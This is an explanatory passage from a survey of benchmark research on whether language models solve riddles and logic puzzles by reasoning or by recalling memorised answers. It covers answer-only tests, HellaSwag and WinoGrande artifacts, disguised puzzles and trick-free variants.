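*RiddleSense* still contained such cues. In *BiRdQA*, Zhang and Wan (2021) gave BERT-Base, an early language model, only the answer options from *RiddleSense*, without the riddles. It scored 42.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. If the model guessed on every item that cues didn't give away, then cues gave away about 28% of the items. With the riddles included, Lin and colleagues had measured 54.2% for BERT-Base on the development set and 42.4% on the test set, so the riddles added either 12 points or 0.2, depending on which set is compared.

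One plausible reason is that some things are typical riddle answers and most neighbours in ConceptNet are not. In Zhang and Wan's own collection of 6,614 English riddles, the answer is "water" 45 times and "clock" 43 times. They therefore took two of the four wrong options for each riddle from the answers to other riddles, and made sure that no training riddle shared an answer with a test riddle. BERT-Base scored 21.4% on this test with the riddles hidden, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and 41.9% with them shown. A stronger model might still beat chance without the riddles, because the other two wrong options did not come from riddle answers. If it ruled those out and guessed among the remaining three, it would be right a third of the time. The Bengali riddle test *BengaliFig* (2025) has a different risk. Its instructions require wrong options to come from other domains than the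 right answer, which could make the right answer stand out.

Jiang and colleagues rewrote their *BRAINTEASER* puzzles to counter memorisation, but they accept that multiple choice lets a model be right for the wrong reasons. The fourth option is always "None of the above", which is rarely correct. *RiddleMasters at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (Take and Tran, 2024) describes an entry to a competition that used these puzzles. "None of the above" was the right answer to nine of the nearly 400 word puzzles in the training set and to none of the 96 in the test set. Take and Tran left it out of the prompt and counted it as the model's answer only if the model chose none of the other three options. GPT-4's score on the word puzzles rose from 60.4% to 90.6%.

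However, they had also changed the wording. The first prompt told GPT-4 to give only its choice, whereas the second let it write something before answering. A third prompt allowed the reply "None" again and asked for reasons for and against each option, and GPT-4 scored 86.5%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from letting GPT-4 reason before it answered. On the sentence puzzles, where "None of the above" was sometimes correct, the second prompt raised the score by only about 3 points.

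### Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

Test makers can also write questions in pairs, so that a cue that helps with one misleads on the other. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by experts, does this. Each problem asks what a pronoun refers to, and changing one word in it gives a second problem with a different answer. For example, in the sentence "The jug did not fit in the box because it was too wide", the word "it" refers to the jug, but if "narrow" replaces "wide", it refers to the box. A solver that always picks the jug will get exactly one of the two right.

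The design did not keep out word association entirely. *Back to Square One* (2021) reports that researchers labelled 37 of the 273 problems as associative. Systems came close to human scores, and *WinoGrande* (2019) asked whether they had acquired common sense or were exploiting such flaws. Its researchers paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems, then filtered them with a program called AfLite.

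*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains how the filter works. A language model turns each problem into a list of numbers, and the filter trains simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists. It discards problems that more than 75% of the classifiers get right, since classifiers this simple are more likely to have found a statistical pattern than to have reasoned. It then repeats the process on the remaining problems. This reduced the set to 12,282 problems. The best systems of 2019 scored between 59.4% and 79.1% on them, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94.0%.

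The filter removed problems such as a pair about advanced rock climbing, which is more closely associated with being strong than with being weak. But *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that it often removed only one twin, and that correlations between words still solve many of the remaining sentences. The paired design no longer protects a sentence against such correlations once its twin is gone.

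### HellaSwag without the question

*HellaSwag* is a widely used commonsense test in which a model reads the start of a text and chooses the most sensible of four endings. The right ending comes from a video description or a how-to article. The original 2018 GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and *HellaSwag* includes only those that fooled the models of the time.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of people. Gemini flagged grammatical errors or typos in the right ending of 24.1% of items and in the wrong endings of 68.6%. In 85.1% of items, it judged that the wrong endings contained something utterly implausible, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" in a car. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, also did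 better when the right ending was the longest, choosing correctly 72% of the time, compared with 59% when it was not.

They then removed the start of the text, or replaced it with the Latin filler "Lorem ipsum", and tested ten models. On average, the models kept about 68% of their choices. That figure includes wrong choices, so accuracy is easier to interpret. When the models chose from a list of the four endings, Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy fell from 92% to 70% and OLMo 2 32B's fell from 86% to 50%, still twice the 25% expected from guessing. For about 18% of the items, all ten models chose the right ending without the start.

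Chizhov and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains this, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong. Their argument is fair for the small models but weaker for Qwen 2.5 32B, which repeated a wrong choice on only 3% of items.

They also ran one model, Gemma 3 12B, on *WinoGrande* and on two versions of *PIQA*, a test that asks which of two methods achieves a practical goal:

| Test | Blind guessing | With the question | Without it |
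|---|---|---|---|
| *HellaSwag* | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| *PIQA* | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| *Global PIQA* (English part) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| *WinoGrande* | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

Only *WinoGrande* scores drop to chance without the puzzle. Its options are single words, which give little away on their own, so this result does not rule out word correlations between the sentence and the options. The high *PIQA* scores are also ambiguous. A method may be so impractical that it would fail whatever the goal, and rejecting it for that reason takes some common sense.

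### When a model works out the missing question

A solver that picks the right option without seeing the question may still be using some of the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A solver could pick the can because it is the only drink, or it could notice what the other three have in common, work out that the question was probably about recycling, and answer that question.

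In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat a solver that always picks the most common answer letter, and Llama 2 reached 58.5% on *HellaSwag*. To check for memorisation, they showed the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, so that only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. No model did much better than the baseline, though this check could not detect a model that had memorised the answer's text without its letter. They also asked Llama 2 to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 cases on *ARC*, a test of school science, it guessed a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the right option. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

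The car engine experiment comes from a follow-up that tested 12 newer models. One of them, GPT-5, scored 55.7% on *ARC* from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' written explanations for their choices on this test. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

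This is good evidence that models can reconstruct a question, but weaker evidence that they used the reconstruction to choose an answer, because a written explanation may not reflect how the model chose. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen the items in training. The defence is less persuasive for riddles, because much of a riddle's difficulty lies in its misleading wording, and a model that works from the options alone never has to deal with that wording, however well it reasons.

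In the *BenchMarker* audit of 12 tests, Balepur and colleagues flagged an item only if models chose the correct answer from the options alone and guessed a question that did not match the original. In *TruthfulQA*, a test built around common misconceptions, models chose correctly from the options alone 83% of the time, but only 6% of items were flagged. In *HellaSwag*, 31% were flagged. Some of these flags are probably due to luck, since a model guessing blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time and will rarely guess the original question.

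The audit also compared scores on flagged and unflagged items when models saw the whole item. Ten models averaged 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the others across the 12 tests, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. There is no sign that these cues raised the full-question scores by much, although the flagged items may be harder.

### Puzzles without their pictures

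Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to pictures. They gave two models 100 puzzles from *PUZZLING-BENCH* that have an image in the question, first with the image and then without it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.5% with the images and 31.6% without them, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.5% and 28.1%. These puzzles have no answer options, so cues in the options cannot explain the correct answers the models gave without the images.

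Recall could explain how a model solves puzzles without seeing their images, but a comparison by date showed no sign of it. Without images, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 31.6% of the puzzles posted after its training cutoff and 25.5% of those from 2020 or earlier. Sharma and colleagues conclude that recall is not the explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because the groups had only 20 and 49 puzzles. The standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of recall.

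Their explanation is that the text alone is enough to solve roughly a third of the puzzles. The geometry results fit this well, since Opus 5.5 solved 63.6% of those puzzles without the picture and did no better with it. If the text describes the whole figure, a model that solves the puzzle without the picture may have reasoned well, but it hasn't shown that it can interpret an image.

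## Puzzles changed in wording or detail

A tester can also change a puzzle's wording or details. A solver who worked out the original should do about as well on a new version of similar difficulty, but one who memorised the answer may fail to recognise the new version, or may recognise it and give the old answer. If the two versions differ in only one controlled respect, they form a *matched pair*, and the original serves as a baseline for the new version.

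### Five kinds of change

In the knights-and-knaves puzzle about Ann and Ben, Ann says, "At least one of Ben and me is a knave." She is a knight and Ben is a knave. A tester can change this puzzle in at least five ways:

| Change | New version | Is the memorised answer still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ann says, "Ben and I are not both knights." | Yes |
| Reordering | Ann's statement comes before the explanation of knights and knaves. | Yes |
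| New setting | Ann and Ben are witnesses in court who each always lie or always tell the truth. Ann says, "At least one of us is a liar." | Yes, after translation |
| Disguised vocabulary | Invented words such as "blick" and "wug" replace "knight" and "knave". | Yes, after translation |
| New facts | Ann says, "Ben and I are both knaves." | No. Ann is now the knave and Ben the knight. |

Only new facts in the puzzle make the memorised answer wrong. A model that succeeds after any other change may have reasoned or may have recognised the puzzle.

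The toy formula A = m + (1 − m)q shows how much the drop in score depends on whether the answers change. Suppose again that a model scores 85% by recalling 40% of the original puzzles (*m*) and getting 75% of the rest right (*q*). If a change stops the model from recognising the puzzles but leaves them equally hard, its score falls by 10 points to *q*, or 75%. Now suppose the tester changes the facts so that the answers change too, and the model repeats the old answer whenever it recognises a puzzle. Its score falls to (1 − m)q, or 45%, and the drop of 40 points equals *m*. Changing the facts can therefore expose recall even in a model that could have solved most of the puzzles without it.

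Both calculations assume that the new version is as hard as the old one, and most disputes about these tests concern that assumption.

### A score for memorisation

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* combines a model's results on original and changed puzzles in one number. Let Acc be the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. Let the *consistency ratio*, CR, be the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a change. The memorisation score is

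LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Acc is the number solved divided by the total, and 1 − CR is the number lost after the change divided by the number solved. The number solved cancels out, so the score is simply the share of all puzzles that the model solved at first and then lost:

LiMem = (solved − still solved after the change) / total

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after a change. Its consistency ratio is 0.6, and its memorisation score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. A model that solves nothing has a memorisation score of zero, so a low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

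The score also counts puzzles that a model solves in their original form but fails in their changed form only because it is unreliable. If a model has memorised nothing and solves each version of every puzzle independently with probability *p*, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half. A score of 0.2 therefore need not indicate memorisation. The score for puzzles outside the training data is a useful comparison, since unreliability should affect those too.

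The researchers trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles of each size, from two islanders to eight. A program then changed the puzzles. Some changes replaced all or part of one islander's statement, which changed the solution. Others altered only the language, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements. The memorisation scores were generally higher for puzzles from the training set than for new ones, and reached about 50% for training puzzles with eight islanders. Changes to the logic reduced the models' accuracy more than most changes to the language did.

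Unlike the other changes of language, swapping the roles so that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth reduced accuracy almost to zero. Llama 3 8B's memorisation score for this change was about 80%. But a model that overlooks the swap and then reasons perfectly will get every islander's role backwards, so that mistake would be expected to produce an accuracy near zero. The researchers suggest that the models disregard the new rule because they associate knights with honesty. The 80% score is evidence of a strong habit, but little evidence of whether the model had memorised particular puzzles.

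Training also helped the models solve new puzzles, and training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on the other sizes. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, whereas random guessing would solve one in 256.

Memorisation and this wider ability grew together during training. Llama 3 8B's memorisation score rose, while the share of its solved training puzzles that it failed after they were changed fell. Both can happen because the score multiplies that share by the model's accuracy on the training puzzles. A model that solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails four fifths of those after a change scores 0.32, while one that solves all of them and fails half after a change scores 0.50.

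Llama 3 8B improved even when every training puzzle had a partly wrong answer, and recalling those answers cannot explain the improvement. GPT-4o-mini did not improve in that case, but it did when at most half of the answers were wrong. The researchers leave open whether the models learned to reason or found shortcut rules that solve only some puzzles. Either way, a model that has memorised a test may still do well on puzzles it has never seen, so memorisation alone does not show that the model is unable to solve them.

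### Trick questions in a new setting

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues changed trick questions in two ways. They reworded each puzzle with a paraphrasing tool and corrected the result by hand. They also moved each puzzle to a new setting, using drafts from GPT-4 that people revised. For example, a cowboy whose horse is named Wednesday became a pilot whose plane is named Tuesday.

The table shows the results for puzzles that depend on the meaning of a sentence. The human scores come from three experts, who answered 102 questions sampled from the whole test.

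| Solver | Original | Reworded | New setting | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 60.8% | 59.3% | 67.9% | 39.7% |
| People | 90.7% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| Random guessing | 25.5% | 24.9% | 22.8% | 1.4% |

Jiang and colleagues argue that a model which understood a puzzle should easily solve all three versions. ChatGPT often did not, but its errors also fit recall poorly. A model that was recalling answers should solve the original and fail in the new setting. ChatGPT solved both the original and the reworded version of 50.7% of the puzzles, and all three versions of 39.7%, so only 11.0% fit this pattern. For 28.2%, it solved the new setting and failed at least one of the other two versions.

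The researchers suspect that the new settings were easier. The original puzzles often use rare words and odd sentence structures to mislead people, and the rewritten ones may have fewer of these. If so, the points ChatGPT gained from easier puzzles could hide any it lost because it could no longer recall the answers.

One of the paper's examples of memorisation is ambiguous. In the original puzzle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog crosses without getting wet because the river is frozen. The models answered both this puzzle and a reworded version correctly. In the version with a new setting, a man who cannot swim has to cross a river without a bridge. The river is frozen again, but the models chose the option that he jumped half a mile. They may have memorised the dog puzzle, but they did not reuse its answer here, even though it was correct.

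### New facts and old answers

A test is more revealing when the old answer becomes wrong, because the tester can look for that answer among the errors. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 versions with different facts and different answers. Many of the new versions are trivially easy. The strongest of the eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals, but did much worse on the changed versions:

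| Model | Score on the 149 changed puzzles |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |
| Five open models | 22.1% to 49.7% |

A model that almost always solves the original puzzles should almost always solve equally hard variants, so unreliability cannot explain a fall from nearly 100% to 60%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute much of the fall to *phantom recall*, their term for when a model confidently gives a memorised solution that doesn't fit the changed puzzle.

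Some of the errors support the view that models repeat memorised answers. In a classic riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that have not eaten in three years. The lions are the safe choice because they have starved to death. In the changed version, the lions have not eaten in three days. One model still chose them, explaining that lions cannot survive that long without food or water. This claim is false, and it is hard to explain except as a justification for the familiar answer.

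Other errors have more than one explanation. In another puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle. In the original, each picks a direction at random, and the chance that any two collide is 3/4. In the new version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Three models answered 3/4, and one of them wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That model may have been recalling the original, but a careful reader might also take the new wording for a mistake and correct it, because nobody picks at random from a single option.

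The puzzle about the dog at the river appears here too, now set on a hot and rainy day. The dog crosses without getting "a single fur wet", and the accepted answer is that it is bald. The marking examples describe a frozen river as another plausible explanation, but markers had to reject it because it differs from the accepted answer. The heat does make ice unlikely, but a solver that had memorised nothing could still fail to think of a bald dog.

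The paper does not establish how hard the changed puzzles are for people, so nobody can say how much these problems lowered the scores. Its abstract says that models do significantly worse than humans, but the human figures it compares with its automatic marking come from three people who marked the models' answers, not from people trying to solve the puzzles. The 149 versions also come from only 25 originals, about six each, so one awkward original can affect several results.

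Longer reasoning seems to help. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 48 of the changed puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The two models differ in other ways, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

### The same logic in different words

Disguising a puzzle removes the words by which a model might recognise it but keeps the logic and the answer the same. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, disguised two famous logic puzzles, the Zebra puzzle and the Einstein puzzle. Each describes five people in a row of houses who differ in five respects, such as their pets and drinks. The solver uses clues such as "the dog-owner drinks coffee" to fill in a grid of 25 cells.

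Beyer and Reed made 19 new versions of each puzzle. In one, they only made the wording more uniform. In some others, they replaced one to five categories, so that drinks might become hobbies. In the rest, they kept the categories but replaced the items, so that yellow might become azure. A model's score was the share of cells it filled correctly. A solver that ignored the clues and placed each item at random in its proper row would average 20%.

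GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell as Beyer and Reed replaced more of its categories, dropping to close to 20% when all five were replaced. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two categories replaced and worse after that.

The most telling result is that when Beyer and Reed disguised only some of a puzzle's categories, R1 filled in the remaining rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the disguised ones. Recalling the published grid would produce exactly this pattern. Because the clues link the rows, errors made while working through them would be unlikely to stay within the disguised categories.

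The new words might have made the puzzles harder to process. Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new puzzles, and open models scored about as well on these as on disguised puzzles of the same size. This suggests that the disguise itself added little difficulty, but the evidence is weak because the scores were already so close to guessing that extra difficulty could hardly have lowered them. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the open models on the new puzzles, correctly filled only 34% of the cells in grids of this size, and most of the others were close to 20%. Beyer and Reed did not run the GPT models or R1 on the new puzzles.

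Seven of the nine models did better on the Zebra puzzle after Beyer and Reed made its wording more uniform. They suggest that the many passive sentences in the well-known version make it harder to read. A well-known wording can therefore make a puzzle harder to work out, even though it can help a model that has memorised the puzzle.

### Languages in disguise

Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, tested several rival explanations for this kind of drop. They started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The solver works out the language's rules and uses them to translate something new.

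The researchers disguised the languages by swapping letters, with a separate set of permitted swaps for each problem. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. A disguise may exchange one pair of vowels for another but may not split a pair, since that would destroy the pattern the solver has to find. With up to six disguises for each problem, the test has 6,995 short questions. The leading models scored about 59% on the originals, and GPT-5 had the best score on the disguised versions, at 48%.

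Khouja and colleagues tested how much harder the disguises made the problems by giving 172 people either the original or the disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems, chosen at random. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions, probably because the words looked unfamiliar. On the same six problems, the models scored 8.6 points lower on average, but the models built for reasoning scored only 5.8 points lower, about the same drop as people. The human figure is rough, and nobody measured the effect on the harder problems, but without this comparison researchers would have counted the whole 5.8-point drop as a sign of shortcuts.

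Another possible explanation is that the disguise disrupts how a model splits text into chunks, called tokens. Tokens often match common strings of letters, which the disguise breaks up. The researchers tested this by splitting the foreign words into single letters for one model, Aya-23-35B. Its scores did not improve on either the original or the disguised problems. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the model scored below 9% to begin with and splitting words into letters may itself lower scores.

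The largest drops came in widely used languages, so unfamiliar spelling alone cannot explain them. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 57 points on the Italian one. A model that knows Italian can translate the sentence without working out any rules. The researchers confirmed this by removing the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the disguised ones, and in some cases it had translated from English into Welsh.

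Models can benefit from such knowledge without having seen the puzzles. Khouja and colleagues also tested some models on five problems from the 2025 competition before they were published online. Disguising these problems lowered scores by a similar amount, although the models could not have memorised the answers. A drop after a disguise can therefore reflect knowledge of the subject rather than memorised answers. Scores on the original puzzles are still a poor measure of reasoning, because a solver who knows the language does not need to reason in the intended way.

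The effect also varied between disguises, and a few raised scores on problems in Navajo and Tadaksahak, a language of Mali. It would therefore be risky to draw a conclusion about a puzzle from only one disguised version.

### Shuffled clues and irrelevant sentences

For *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) collected 1,737 puzzles from practice papers for Indian government exams. They shuffled the clues in some puzzles or added one irrelevant sentence, then gave the changed puzzles to a single model, Qwen's QwQ 32B.

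| Type of puzzle | Unchanged | Clues shuffled | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating arrangements | 17.7% | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Family relations | 42.5% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| Codes | 27.6% | not tested | 23.8% |

Halder and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is fragile. The irrelevant sentence raised the score on the family puzzles, and they suggest that it may have done so by disrupting a poor method and forcing the model to use a better one.

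Chance is a simpler explanation. Family puzzles make up about 8% of the collection, or roughly 140 items, so a rise of 2.7 points represents about four more correct answers. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points for both the family puzzles and the codes, and 2.5 points for the seating puzzles. None of the five changes in the table exceeds twice its standard error. The runs used the same puzzles, so the true standard errors may be smaller, but calculating them requires knowing how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

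A larger and more reliable drop would still provide little evidence about memorised answers, since shuffling a puzzle's clues does not change its answer. It would suggest that the model depends on the order of the clues, as people may too. A clue that begins with "she" can become ambiguous when it no longer follows the sentence about the woman, and some orders make the clues easier to work through.

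### Turning a new puzzle into an old one

All these tests treat recall and reasoning as opposites. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that this leaves out a strategy people also use, which they call *reduction*. A solver turns a new puzzle *x* into a known puzzle f(x) and uses the known solution. Memorisation is the special case in which the new puzzle is already the known one, so f(x) = x.

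Their example is the Muddy Children puzzle. Each child can see whether the others have muddy foreheads but cannot see their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks in repeated rounds whether the children know if they are muddy. Suppose two children are muddy. In the first round, each of them sees one muddy forehead and cannot tell whether their own is muddy too. But if either were clean, the other would have seen only clean foreheads and known at once. Since neither knew, both can conclude in the second round that they are muddy.

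Gabay and colleagues built a "reduction ladder" of three steps, each further from the familiar puzzle. The first step is the Muddy Children puzzle with ten children and varying numbers. The second has the same logic, but gymnasts find out who has reached an Olympic final. In the third, each gymnast knows the results of only some of the others, as set out in a grid of zeros and ones, and the announcement gives a maximum instead of a minimum. Four of the eight models they tested did little or no better on the first step than always giving the most common answer would. They also read 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written solutions at each step and noted whether it had treated the puzzle as a version of a known one.

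| Step | Puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy | Solutions that used reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 1,320 | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts | 1,320 | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts with partial information | 374 | 66.8% | 15% |

Gemini's results barely changed with the new story, so it had not merely memorised a text about muddy children. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the model succeeds by reduction and struggles when it has to reason about what others know. Their argument assumes that a solver who reasons about others' knowledge would do equally well at every step.

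That assumption is doubtful. When everyone can see everyone else, a simple rule gives the answer. If *k* children are muddy and the father announces that at least *q* are, where *q* is one or more, the muddy children will know in round k − q + 1. With partial information, no such count is enough, and the solver has to track what each of ten gymnasts can infer from a different set of facts. This would be harder for anyone, and the paper gives no human scores. Gemini's own solutions also count against the conclusion. At the first step, 38% of them did not use reduction, yet the model got only 2.4% of the puzzles wrong. If the 100 solutions are typical, it must have solved most of those puzzles by reasoning about what the children know. (The written solutions may not match how the model actually reached its answers, as the researchers acknowledge.)

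A later version of the paper separates the story from the structure by using well-known and newly invented stories, each with full and with partial information. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to puzzles whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no".

| Model | Known story, full information | New story, full information | Known story, partial information | New story, partial information |
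|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The three larger models scored no lower when the story was new, and with partial information they did better on the new stories than on the known ones. Changing who could see whom did lower their scores. A test that changed only the story would have missed this weakness, and making both changes at once would not have shown which one caused it.

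Reduction involves both recall and inference. A solver who notices that the gymnast and muddy children puzzles pose the same problem has remembered a solution, but has also worked out that being in the final corresponds to being muddy. Mathematicians often solve new problems this way. The method goes wrong when the solver does not check that the answer carries over. It carries over from the children to the gymnasts, but not from ants that choose a direction at random to ants that all walk clockwise. A model that answers 3/4 to both ant puzzles has matched them without checking how the ants choose their directions.

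## Puzzles that look like riddles but have no trick

When a model gives the old answer to an altered puzzle, it may have recalled that answer, or it may have fallen back on it because the new version was too hard. A tester can rule out the second explanation by making the new version easier than the original. One such version is a *trick-free puzzle*, a known riddle or puzzle edited so that the plain, literal answer is correct.

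In a well-known riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In July 2025, Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, reported that its researchers had edited the riddle to state that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother. The edited riddle states who the surgeon is, so added difficulty cannot explain the mistake.

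### What errors on easy puzzles measure

Let *h* be the share of trick-free puzzles to which a model wrongly gives a trick answer, and let *e* be its accuracy on the others. Its score is

A = (1 − h)e

If the puzzles are so easy that *e* is close to 1, the error rate is close to *h*. A model that scores 60% then gives trick answers to about 40% of them. With most altered puzzles, *e* could be well below 1, so a score of 60% might only mean the puzzles were hard.

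The value of *h* does not measure how many of the original riddles a model has memorised. A model can have memorised a riddle and still detect a change to it, or it can give a trick answer to a puzzle that only resembles riddles in its training data. A low *h* isn't enough to show flexible reasoning either, because a solver that takes every question literally will have an *h* of zero and fail most genuine riddles. The tester also needs scores on the original riddles. *e* is close to 1 only if the puzzles are as easy as their writer thinks, which the tester can check by giving them to people.

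### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made trivial versions, called *unpuzzles*, of 97 famous logic puzzles. One original has a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person to walk past opens them all, the second closes every second locker, the third closes every third locker if it is open and opens it if it is closed, and so on up to the hundredth person. Ten lockers end up open, because only the ten square numbers from 1 to 100 have an odd number of divisors. In the trivial version only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 lockers open, but a Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

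Every model did worse on the trivial versions. Four people marked the answers. For eight of the ten models, they also noted whether each solution to a trivial version contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle.

| Model | Original | Trivial version | Solutions with remnants of the original (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not assessed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 |
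| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not assessed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 |

The best evidence that familiarity caused the errors is that, across the eight models, about 82% of the wrong answers contained remnants of the original puzzles' solutions. In the worst cases, which Malek and colleagues call "delirium", the model gave almost exactly the original solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 20 of the 97 trivial puzzles and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40.

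One such puzzle alters a classic psychology question about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, since everyone in the second group is also in the first. The trivial version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. OpenAI's o1 explained at length the fallacy that the original question tests, and wrongly chose the bank teller.

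Remnants also turned up in some correct answers. In another puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, because each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of 3.

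The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 answered yes, but it showed only that the remainders did not rule out an all-maroon island, which does not prove that the chameleons can reach that state. A marker who looked only at the final answer would have missed this gap in the reasoning.

Malek and colleagues also moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to new settings. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. If a model fails on the chameleons and succeeds on the fans, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar wording probably misled it. All nine models they tested scored higher in the new settings, by 5 to 19 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. o3 had scored 73% on the originals of these 64 puzzles, so for this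 group it showed no drop at all on the trivial versions. (These scores are not comparable with those in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed 45 correct answers on the 33 remaining originals to reach its overall score, so the two comparisons must have used different answers or different marking.)

The way the researchers chose the puzzles exaggerates both effects. They told the people writing the trivial versions to check that large models still gave the old answer or used the old solution, and to try again if not, which lowers scores on those versions. They accepted a puzzle in a new setting only if the model that had written it could answer it, which raises scores in the new settings. The failures on trivial puzzles are real, but the percentages overstate how often models would fail on trivial puzzles chosen without this filter. The paper also gives no human scores, so the claim that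 the answers are obvious rests on the judgement of the people who wrote the puzzles.

### Thirty riddles and their trick-free twins

Fascendini and colleagues did test people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, while keeping its structure and approximate length. They call the results "riddle riddles". The cowboy now leaves on a day that fits the length of his stay, and the three girls who shared one umbrella on a dry walk now share three in the rain. The 30 also include the riddle about the starved lions, but with a single lion behind one of three doors. In the altered version, the lion last ate three days ago and the safe door leads to "a room of nothing".

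The researchers gave nine models each of the 60 items ten times, for a total of 5,400 responses, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. A language model then marked each answer as right or wrong and classified its approach as literal or "inventive", which meant relying on a trick or an unusual reading. The researchers left out 87 responses that were missing or whose approach was unclear.

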